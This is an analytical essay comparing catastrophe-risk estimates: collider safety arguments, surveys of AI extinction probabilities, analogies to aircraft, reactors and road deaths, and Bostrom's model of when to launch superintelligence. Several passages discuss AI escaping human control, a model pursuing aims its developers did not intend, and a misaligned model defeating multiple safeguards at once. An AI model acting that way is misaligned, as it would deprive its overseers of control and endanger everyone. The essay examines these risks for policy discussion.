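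Busza and colleagues first wrote that even an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk from RHIC left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the claim after Kent criticised it, and later calculations lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000. Kent suspects they misjudged what the Moon's survival shows. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made tens of thousands of dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be extremely unlikely. But if the risk from RHIC were exactly at their limit, cosmic rays would have made only one on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. A limit with 95% confidence would have to be about three times higher.

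Kent's main objection is that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a chance of killing everybody is at least as bad if the expected number of deaths is the same. Álvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. But the multiplication is correct if the result is called an upper limit on expected deaths.

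To find a better standard, Kent turned to British policy on radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing certain risks until they were below one in a million a year. Such an accident might kill about five people. The same expected deaths from a global catastrophe would require a yearly chance of:

0.000001 × 5 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵

If future generations count as well, his factor of ten million lowers this to 10⁻²².

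Kent is also making a risk comparison, and the result depends on which policy he uses. The British limit for accidents that kill 50 people gives about 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, which is 2,000 times less strict than his figure for radioactive waste. But Dar's main upper limit on the risk is still more than 1,000 times higher than 2 × 10⁻¹², and only Busza's most favourable assumptions give a limit close to that figure. Kent's criticism therefore doesn't depend on his choice of an unusually strict policy.

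The strongest reply to Kent's standard is that it leaves out the benefits of research. Kent accepts that a discovery might save many lives, but notes that the physicists had argued that the risk was negligible, not that it was worth taking. People have accepted larger risks when the stakes seemed high enough. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of destroying life on Earth had been above three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit would have meant some 7,000 expected deaths. The physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made up the figure, and the project's analysis contained no such probability.

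Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed accepting any man-made risk of extinction smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent replies that a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more people die of natural causes.

### When the argument may be wrong

In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent warned that even a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake is alarmingly high when a mistake could destroy the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a calculation. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe *X* if its argument *A* is sound. The probability that people need is:

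P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe follows is then one in a million, so the total risk is about 1,000 times the report's figure. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same correction would hardly change it.

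Serious mistakes are common enough to make this a practical problem. Dar's argument takes about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument has a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the limit it produces. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. Kent's article misstated Busza's most cautious limit by a factor of two until he corrected it in 2015.

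The argument for RHIC also had a gap. The Earth's survival is poor evidence that such catastrophes are rare, because people can only live on a planet that has survived. In 2005, five years after RHIC started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom addressed this problem by considering when the Earth formed. They argued that if planets were often destroyed, most observers would live early in the universe's history, before their planets were destroyed. The Earth formed fairly late, so such disasters must be rare. They put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

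Ord and colleagues reasonably treat this episode as a warning, but the corrected limit was lower than Dar's. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't usually mean that the activity is dangerous. This makes the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument the most important number in their formula, and nobody knows how to estimate it. Their figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. Someone who put the chance at one in a billion would end up close to the report's figure.

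They apply the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at CERN. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They claim only that nobody had given good reasons to think it was that low, not that it is higher.

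The main worry at the LHC was black holes, and physicists answered it with three arguments. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and already destroyed it. And if they could lose their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Relying on three arguments is much safer than relying on one, because all three would have to fail for there to be a danger. But the arguments share some physics, so one mistake could weaken more than one.

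*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicists published no probability for such a disaster, but that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that figure as the overall risk. A table comparing it with the risk of lightning would make the difference look enormous but leave out most of the real uncertainty.

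A critic can reply that this reasoning would forbid everything, because if tiny probabilities count, anybody can block an activity by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection under the name "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues answer that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but the same is true of holding on to it, so the two possibilities cancel out. With a collider, somebody has proposed a way in which running the machine could cause a disaster, and there is no matching story about leaving it switched off.

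They acknowledge that their method could be mistaken. But even if there is a 90% chance that a report's estimate of one in a billion is correct, a 10% chance that the risk is really one in a million raises the overall risk to about one in 10 million. They recommend having one team assess the danger while another tries to show that the first is wrong. Kent would also have society agree on an acceptable limit before anyone proposes an experiment, and would include experts with no stake in the result. Both precautions would cost very little compared with building a collider.

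## AI catastrophe estimates compared with aircraft, reactors and road deaths

The physicists who assessed colliders argued over chances of 1 in 100,000 at most. Many of the people who study or build AI systems put the chance of human extinction, or something close to it, at 10% or more. Critics therefore use risk comparisons to argue against the technology, saying that nobody would board an aircraft or license a reactor at such odds.

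### The plane and its engineers

The best-known version comes from a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had said there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone on board. They then cited a 2022 survey of more than 700 leading researchers and said that half of them gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

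The numbers come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Three of its questions bear on the essay's claim:

| Chance of | Median answer |
|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction, if machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% |
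| AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| The same outcome because people cannot control AI | 10% |

Only the last row fits what Harari and his co-authors wrote, and AI Impacts put that question to a random subset of respondents, so far fewer than 700 people answered it. Its median is also higher than the median for extinction from AI in general, which is inconsistent because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggests that the difference was due to chance, or that respondents found the more specific story more believable.

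Raskin was more accurate in a later interview with the broadcaster Lester Holt, who answered the plane question by saying he would stay at the gate. According to the summary in *Video Link*, Raskin said nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That matches the answers to the first question, on which 48% gave 10% or more and a quarter gave zero.

The respondents also hadn't necessarily built the AI systems that the plane represents. They had published conference papers, so "half of aeronautics researchers" would be a closer parallel than "half the engineers".

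The claim that "half of AI researchers say 10%" has since become a fair summary, provided that the speaker mentions disempowerment as well as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the 2023 survey's general question about extinction or disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts ran the newest edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that 2,052 of 19,874 invited researchers replied and that the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

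Current and former employees of AI companies have given higher figures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems act on human values, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

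### Counted rates and judged probabilities

The mathematician Giansiracusa (2023) objected to the plane analogy the day after the essay appeared. He wrote that flight safety depends on well-understood physics, mechanics and data, while the AI estimates were "just made-up numbers".

An accident rate is one count divided by another. Barnett's estimate of 1 death per 70 million passenger flights comes from several years of flight records, and anyone can check it against later years. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% is reporting how strongly he expects an event that has never happened. Humanity's survival to that date wouldn't prove him wrong, because he gave it a 90% chance.

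*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the objection more carefully. It distinguishes three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability: induction, as when an insurer uses records of past crashes; deduction from a well-tested theory, as when an astronomer calculates an asteroid's orbit; and, failing those, the forecaster's subjective judgment. The essay accepts subjective judgment for academic work and private decisions, but not as grounds for burdensome public policies such as restricting the open release of AI models.

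One experiment suggests that people's estimates of AI risk may depend heavily on how the question is asked. Researchers told some people about other rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them for the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. The familiar risks may have changed the estimates, but the answer format changed too, so we can't tell how much of the drop the examples caused. AI Impacts knows of no other study that has found the effect, and notes that researchers who have thought hard about the subject don't give lower numbers than those who haven't.

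Researchers also disagree about who answers the surveys and how the questions lead them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 edition after reading it. He told Scientific American that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among people who had given little thought to superhuman machines, so the participation of committed worriers can't explain that result. But this reply doesn't address the effect of the wording, which all respondents saw.

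AI Impacts itself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, also doubts his own estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10% within a decade doesn't seem unreasonable.

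Giansiracusa is right that expert estimates differ from rates based on accident records, but a passenger could still sensibly act on an estimate. A new aircraft has no accident record before its first flight, yet a test pilot who hears that half the engineers expect trouble should stay on the ground. Estimates of reactor risk also came from models long before there were enough accidents to calculate a rate. An unreliable 10% estimate of AI catastrophe may still be a good reason to investigate, even though it measures the danger poorly.

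### What 10% means in a year

Road deaths are usually yearly figures, so a comparison needs a yearly figure for AI too. If *P* is the chance of catastrophe over *n* years and the risk is the same every year, then:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

For a 10% chance by 2100, about 74 years away, the formula gives 0.14% a year, or about 1,400 micromorts. The 1,602 deaths on British roads in 2024 amount to about 24 micromorts per resident. The table applies the formula to several estimates, including one of roughly 3% this century, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites from an earlier forecasting tournament.

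| Chance of catastrophe | Period | Micromorts a year | Compared with British roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 years | 330,000 | 14,000 times |
| 10% | 10 years | 10,500 | 440 times |
| 10% | to 2100 | 1,400 | 60 times |
| 3% | to 2100 | 410 | 17 times |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 105 | 4 times |

A 10% risk would have to be spread over about 4,400 years to match the annual risk of dying on the roads. A risk of 1,400 micromorts a year equals that of taking about 100,000 flights a year, or 270 a day, at Barnett's rate for flying. It is also about 2,800 times the risk of prompt death that the NRC's safety goals allow for people living beside a reactor, which is half a micromort a year.

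The period an estimate covers matters as much as the percentage, but survey respondents often gave no period. Two of AI Impacts' three extinction questions have no time limit, and the other covers the next 100 years. In 2023 the median answer to each was 5% or 10%, so respondents as a group barely distinguished between the next century and all of the future. Anyone who converts the survey's 10% into a yearly risk therefore has to choose a period. Irving's 50% would be 9,300 micromorts a year if he meant by 2100, or 67,000 if he meant within the next decade.

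The plane analogy obscures the choice of time period, because a flight lasts a few hours and the passenger faces the whole 10% risk at once. A closer analogy would be a 74-year voyage.

The conversion also spreads the risk evenly over time, although most of it may depend on systems that nobody has built yet, so the risk could be very low this year and much higher in 2035. It counts every catastrophe as death for everyone, but AI Impacts has some evidence that respondents were often thinking of outcomes other than literal extinction. If extinction accounted for only a fifth of the 10%, the figure to 2100 would fall to about 270 micromorts, which is still 11 times the risk on British roads.

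### Russell's reactor standard

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI with nuclear power. He argues that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

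His multiples imply a yearly risk of 0.1%, or about 10% over a century. If the 10% risk were instead spread over Hubinger's ten years, AI would be at least one million to ten million times too dangerous.

The New World makes a similar comparison, in which people accept a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of a meltdown and might accept a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction, while some chief executives acknowledge a risk closer to 1 in 10. The two extinction figures differ by a factor of ten million, but only if the 1 in 10 is also a yearly chance, and most estimates imply a much lower yearly chance than that.

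Reactors have melted down far more often than either of Russell's figures would suggest. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had five meltdowns between them in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about 1 in 4,000 a year for each reactor. The NRC's benchmark for serious core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times looser than Russell's one in ten million. His one-in-a-million figure is closer to the NRC's goal for a large release of radioactive material, which a meltdown doesn't always cause.

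But Russell is also lenient in moving from meltdowns to extinction, tightening the limit only 10 to 100 times. The worst accident in the *Reactor Safety Study* would have killed about 48,000 people, and the world's population is about 170,000 times larger. Dividing the NRC's 1 in 10,000 by 170,000 gives a limit of about 1 in 1.7 billion a year, slightly stricter than Russell's strictest figure. Most meltdowns would kill far fewer than 48,000 people, so matching their expected deaths would require an even lower limit for extinction.

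So Russell's conclusion doesn't depend on whether he has the right reactor standard, but it does depend on the estimate for AI. If the true chance of extinction were a millionth of 5%, as the lightning experiment might suggest, and were spread evenly until 2100, it would be about 1 in 1.5 billion a year, which would satisfy his strictest limit.

### Tegmark and the first atomic test

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had worked with Bostrom on the risk from colliders, compares AI with the first atomic test in July 1945. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he did a calculation for AI like Arthur Compton's for the bomb, and put the chance that a highly advanced system would threaten humanity's existence at 90%. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, Compton had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at slightly less than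 one in three million. Tegmark and three of his students want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an extremely powerful AI would escape human control.

The ratio of 2.7 million between Tegmark's 90% and Compton's figure is a weak basis for comparing the dangers of AI and the test, because Bethe thought Compton had made up his figure. The two probabilities also describe different risks. Compton's was supposedly the chance of disaster from a test that was about to happen, while Tegmark's is the chance that a highly advanced AI would escape human control if somebody built one, which would not necessarily kill everyone.

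The calculation behind the Trinity test is a better precedent for AI companies than the probability attached to it. The Manhattan Project's physicists compared the energy that a reaction in the air would produce with the energy the hot gas would lose, and found that the losses would be greater. Other physicists could check each step. An AI company that followed their example would have to publish an argument about what keeps its system under control, because a probability without such an argument would be of little use.

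### Benefits, alternatives and the right to refuse

The critics argue that people reject a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, that AI is at least as dangerous, and that people should therefore reject AI. Hansson calls this kind of argument the converse sheer size fallacy. The objections to the plant manager's comparison with driving apply here too.

The first concerns benefits. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two members of her family. Any sane passenger would refuse. But if she were bleeding and had a 20% chance of dying during the wait, she might tell him to jump. Refusing is easy in the taxi story because the benefit is tiny, and in the plane story because the purpose of the trip is left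 out.

Many researchers expect large benefits from AI. In the 2022 survey, respondents on average gave a 24% chance to an "extremely good" long-run outcome from machines that outdo people at everything, and a 14% chance to an extremely bad one. Quoting only the chance of disaster therefore omits the larger chance the same people gave to a very good outcome. Even together, the two figures don't show that the gamble is worth taking, because extinction can't be undone, while a good outcome would still be good if it arrived late.

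A passenger at the gate can also ask for another plane or wait while mechanics inspect this one. For AI, the alternatives include slower development and more safety research. In the newest AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more safety research, but they disagreed about which pace of development would make them most optimistic: 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. So a researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10% may still want to continue development, perhaps because they think a slower pace wouldn't reduce that chance.

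A single company may have fewer options than the passenger. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the heads of the main AI companies want to disarm but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If he is right, a company that stops removes only its own contribution to the risk, which could be much less than 10%. But Irving thinks companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could simply stop, according to a Czech press report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

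The plane analogy is strongest on consent. Passengers can refuse to board, but nobody can opt out of an AI that might kill everyone, and Harari and his co-authors complain that technology companies are racing to put all of humanity on the plane. The same objection applied to the plant manager, whose neighbours couldn't turn off his emissions. But being unable to opt out doesn't give each person a veto. If Holt refuses to board, the other passengers can still fly, whereas stopping AI also stops it for a patient who hopes it will find her a cure. People have to decide together, through governments, and no decision will have everyone's consent.

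### Limits borrowed from other industries

To set a limit, a government would need to know how much risk people will tolerate. In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents said there was a moderate risk. The poll measured how much risk people believe there is, which may differ from how much they would accept.

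Finkel and Johnson's survey is a rough guide to how much risk people tolerate. Respondents typically accepted a lifetime risk of death from a consumer product of at most 1 in 570. Spread over 70 years, that is about 25 micromorts a year, almost the same as the risk of dying on British roads. A 10% chance of death is 57 times that lifetime limit. But the respondents were considering a disease that might kill them individually. Some people would presumably set a stricter limit for an event that would also kill their children and everyone else.

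Other proposals borrow a limit from general risk management. In late 2025, MIT researchers surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries, in three rounds, about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks. The experts judged 18 of these more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Under many risk frameworks, according to IDM, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable" and would normally trigger mandatory precautions. The experts expected five of the risks to stay above 10% even with cost-effective precautions.

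The result is less alarming than it sounds because the study set a low bar for catastrophe. It counted losses of over $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, as well as more than a million deaths. Several American hurricanes since 2005 have cost more than $100 billion, so hurricanes would also exceed the 10% limit, though nobody treats them as a threat to human survival. The experts also had different priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked them for their three greatest concerns, and only 26.8% named the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

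Russell told NDTV that governments should set a separate limit for each type of consequence. An expensive storm and the end of the world would then fall under different limits, but officials would still need a reliable risk estimate to compare with each one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies would first state how much risk is too much, then use that figure to decide which dangerous abilities a model may have before they add safeguards. In daily decisions, they would mainly test for those abilities, which are easier to measure than the risk.

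Developers also describe risk in words. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, rated alignment risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and misalignment risk "low" for Opus 5.5 in September. Alignment risk and misalignment risk both refer to the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The ratings have no numbers attached, so readers can't compare "low" with a limit for reactors or tell whether the risk rose between the two models. "Low" could mean one in a thousand to an engineer at an AI company and one in a billion to one who certifies aircraft. The ratings don't contradict Hubinger, since each covers one model and he was talking about a decade of future systems.

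### A demand for proof

Russell also argues, without relying on anybody's estimate, that developers should have to show that the risk of losing control is below a defined limit before they release a system. Under such a rule, an aircraft manufacturer would have to show that its plane won't crash, rather than passengers having to prove that it will. If the manufacturer's engineers have serious doubts, it hasn't yet shown this.

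Giansiracusa's objection supports this version of the argument. If AI has no equivalent of the physics and data behind flight safety, nobody can say whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in criticising predictions of doom that scientific claims must be falsifiable. The same standard applies to a company's claim that its system is safe.

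Showing that a system meets Russell's limit would be extremely hard. If a system runs for *n* years without failing, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its yearly failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 million would therefore take 300 million years of operation without a failure. Waiting to see whether a system fails is also not a workable test when the failure would be human extinction.

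Regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft makers show that a design meets this standard by testing its parts and calculating how often they would fail together. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation works only if the failures are independent and the engineers know what can go wrong. An AI model with the wrong aims might defeat several safeguards for the same reason, so multiplying their failure rates could greatly understate the danger.

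With present methods, a strict demand for proof would probably ban the most powerful systems. Russell seems willing to accept that, since he signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for such a ban. A developer can reply that nobody asked for such proof before releasing electricity or the internet, and that people who would lose by a ban deserve an argument based on more than a survey. However, people had time to learn from accidents with those technologies. If a company's own safety staff expect a 10% chance of disaster, a regulator who can't get proof that the risk is as low as one in 100 million could still refuse a licence until the company explains why its staff are wrong.

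## AI risk compared with natural death and natural extinction

The risk from AI can also be compared with natural extinction and with natural death, and the two comparisons support opposite conclusions. Natural disasters wipe out species like ours so rarely that a 10% chance of extinction from AI seems unacceptably high by comparison. But everyone alive today will eventually die even without AI, and an AI that could delay death for centuries might be worth a large risk.

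### How rarely nature causes extinction

Nobody has a record of human extinctions to count, and adding up the known hazards would miss any that scientists haven't discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, therefore started from how long humanity has already lasted. If natural causes carry a constant yearly extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is:

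P = e^(−μ*t*)

Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have less than one chance in a million of lasting that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 it would have a 10% chance, so a rate above that is unlikely but possible. Older starting points give lower limits:

| Starting point | Years survived | Rate almost certainly below | Rate probably below |
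|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Similar fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

The last row treats the survival of the whole genus as if it were the survival of our species. Most species in the genus died out, so 1 in 87,000 is a safer figure to use.

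The method assumes that natural risks have stayed the same or fallen. Like the collider arguments, it must also account for survivorship bias, because only a species that lasts long enough to develop science can estimate its own extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that correcting for this bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two if the abilities behind science can arise by chance at any time. In that case, if extinction were common, the few species that developed science would have done so early and would have a short history.

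The limits fail only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to appear. The researchers think this is implausible, partly because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe. Other evidence agrees with their limits. Their highest estimate of the extinction risk for a typical mammal species is about 1 in 560,000 a year.

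### Whether the natural rate sets a limit

A 10% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.14% a year. That is roughly 120 times the rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and 20 times the most cautious limit in the table. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) ranks AI far above every natural hazard as a threat to humanity's future.

The comparison is useful for setting priorities. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that limited resources may be better spent on dangers of our own making, though they admit that the evidence on those dangers is far more speculative. Their main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, which is only a supposition, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000.

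It is much harder to see why the natural rate should limit how much risk people may add. AI adds the same risk whether the natural rate is high or low, just as a reactor adds the same amount of radiation whatever the background level.

The natural extinction rate measures how much risk an AI could remove by protecting humanity from natural hazards. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the total risk from nature would take about 9,000 years to reach 10%. Protecting humanity from asteroids and volcanoes is therefore a very weak reason to take a 10% chance of extinction now, and a much weaker one than protecting people from ordinary death.

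### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure disease and reverse ageing. Critics compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill him at once, but he will die soon without it.

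His simplest model counts only the expected years of life of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect another 1,400 years. Launching it with a chance *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97%. The limit barely depends on the exact number of years, since 1,000 years would still give 96%.

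The main objection to the plant manager's comparison with driving doesn't apply to this argument, since Bostrom doesn't say that people should accept AI because they already accept heart disease. He names a benefit and compares it with the alternative of going without, and in his argument the same people get the benefit and bear the risk. This is what *Acceptable Risk* recommends, so anyone who rejects his conclusion has to find fault with his premises.

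### The price of a year's delay

The patient could also wait for a better surgeon. For AI, waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die in the meantime. Suppose launching now carries a risk *p*, and a share *d* of the population will die within a year. On the same narrow count, if *d* is small, a year's wait is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than about:

*d* × (1 − *p*)

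The factor of 1 − *p* is there because people who die while waiting lose only a chance of success, not a certainty.

Bostrom works out the best delay under several sets of assumptions. The next table gives his results when safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. Each row after the first adds an assumption to the row above.

| What the model counts | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
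|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

So the argument doesn't support haste at every level of risk. Someone who puts the risk at 50% should want a delay of 7 to 11 years, even if they ignore future generations.

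The short delays also depend on an unrealistic death rate. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that each person has a constant 2.5% chance of dying every year. But most people die late in life, and 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people a year, so the model overstates deaths in the first year of a delay more than threefold. Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, but using the true rate in his formula raises the best wait for a 20% risk from 8 months to about 11 years, or slightly less if we allow for the population getting older.

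Bostrom advises moving quickly until the technology exists and then perhaps pausing briefly before using it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest at that point, because researchers could test the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or into military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. These are reasonable worries, but he leaves them out of his model, which also assumes that a company racing its competitors could stop at the last moment.

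### Wealth and longer life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but could cause extinction in any year. According to Bostrom's summary, the best choice depends heavily on how fast extra spending loses its value to people who are already rich. The planner should also tolerate far more risk if the AI lowers death rates.

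A simplified version with a single gamble shows why. Suppose a woman spends $40,000 a year and values a year of life at $240,000, six times as much. That is close to what American agencies imply when they value a life at $10 million, if she has 40 years left. Suppose also that each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her well-being. In units of one year's current spending, a year of her life is now worth 6, and multiplying her income by ten would raise it to:

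6 + ln 10 ≈ 8.3

She should then accept a risk of death of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%. If her income could grow without limit, she should eventually accept almost any risk.

Now suppose that each doubling of income adds only half as much value as the one before. A year at ten times her income is then worth 6.9, and she should accept a risk of at most 13%. Even unlimited wealth would raise a year's value only to 7 and the acceptable risk to 14%. But if the AI doubled the length of her life and left her income unchanged, she should accept a risk of up to 50% by the same calculation.

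In earlier work, Jones argued that as people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to extra spending. This suggests that rich countries should be more cautious than poor ones about dangerous growth. The case for accepting a very large risk from AI therefore rests mainly on the prospect of longer lives, and it is much weaker for someone who expects AI only to make the economy bigger.

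### Doubts about the benefit

A superintelligence that kills nobody might still fail to stop ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97% to 33%. If a safe launch instead brought a 10% chance of a 1,400-year life expectancy and otherwise changed nothing, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%. With a 1% chance, the limit would be 25%.

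The argument therefore holds even under a good deal of doubt, but only because Bostrom treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. To allow for this, he uses a curve from health economics, which lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%. Researchers can only have fitted such a curve to choices about ordinary lifespans, so applying it to 1,400 years is largely a guess.

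The average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received them. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the acceptable risk would fall to roughly 1 in 80,000. Another commenter pointed out that, under the simplest model, a plan to kill 97% of people for certain would be acceptable if the remaining 3% lived slightly longer than 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. That is a fair description of the model, but it means that the figure of 97% is not a basis for deciding whether to launch.

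Death may also not be the worst outcome. A third commenter feared that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The simplest model can't represent an outcome worse than death, because it gives a failed launch a value of zero.

### Other routes to a longer life

Medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of more limited AI. Bostrom accepts that this would justify waiting longer to launch superintelligence, just as the heart patient has less reason to risk surgery if a pill might soon do the same job. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to postpone the launch for 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to live until then.

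However, he treats this as a variation on the main model and doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is. This is a serious omission, because the choice he describes, between superintelligence and death in about 40 years, depends on there being no other treatment.

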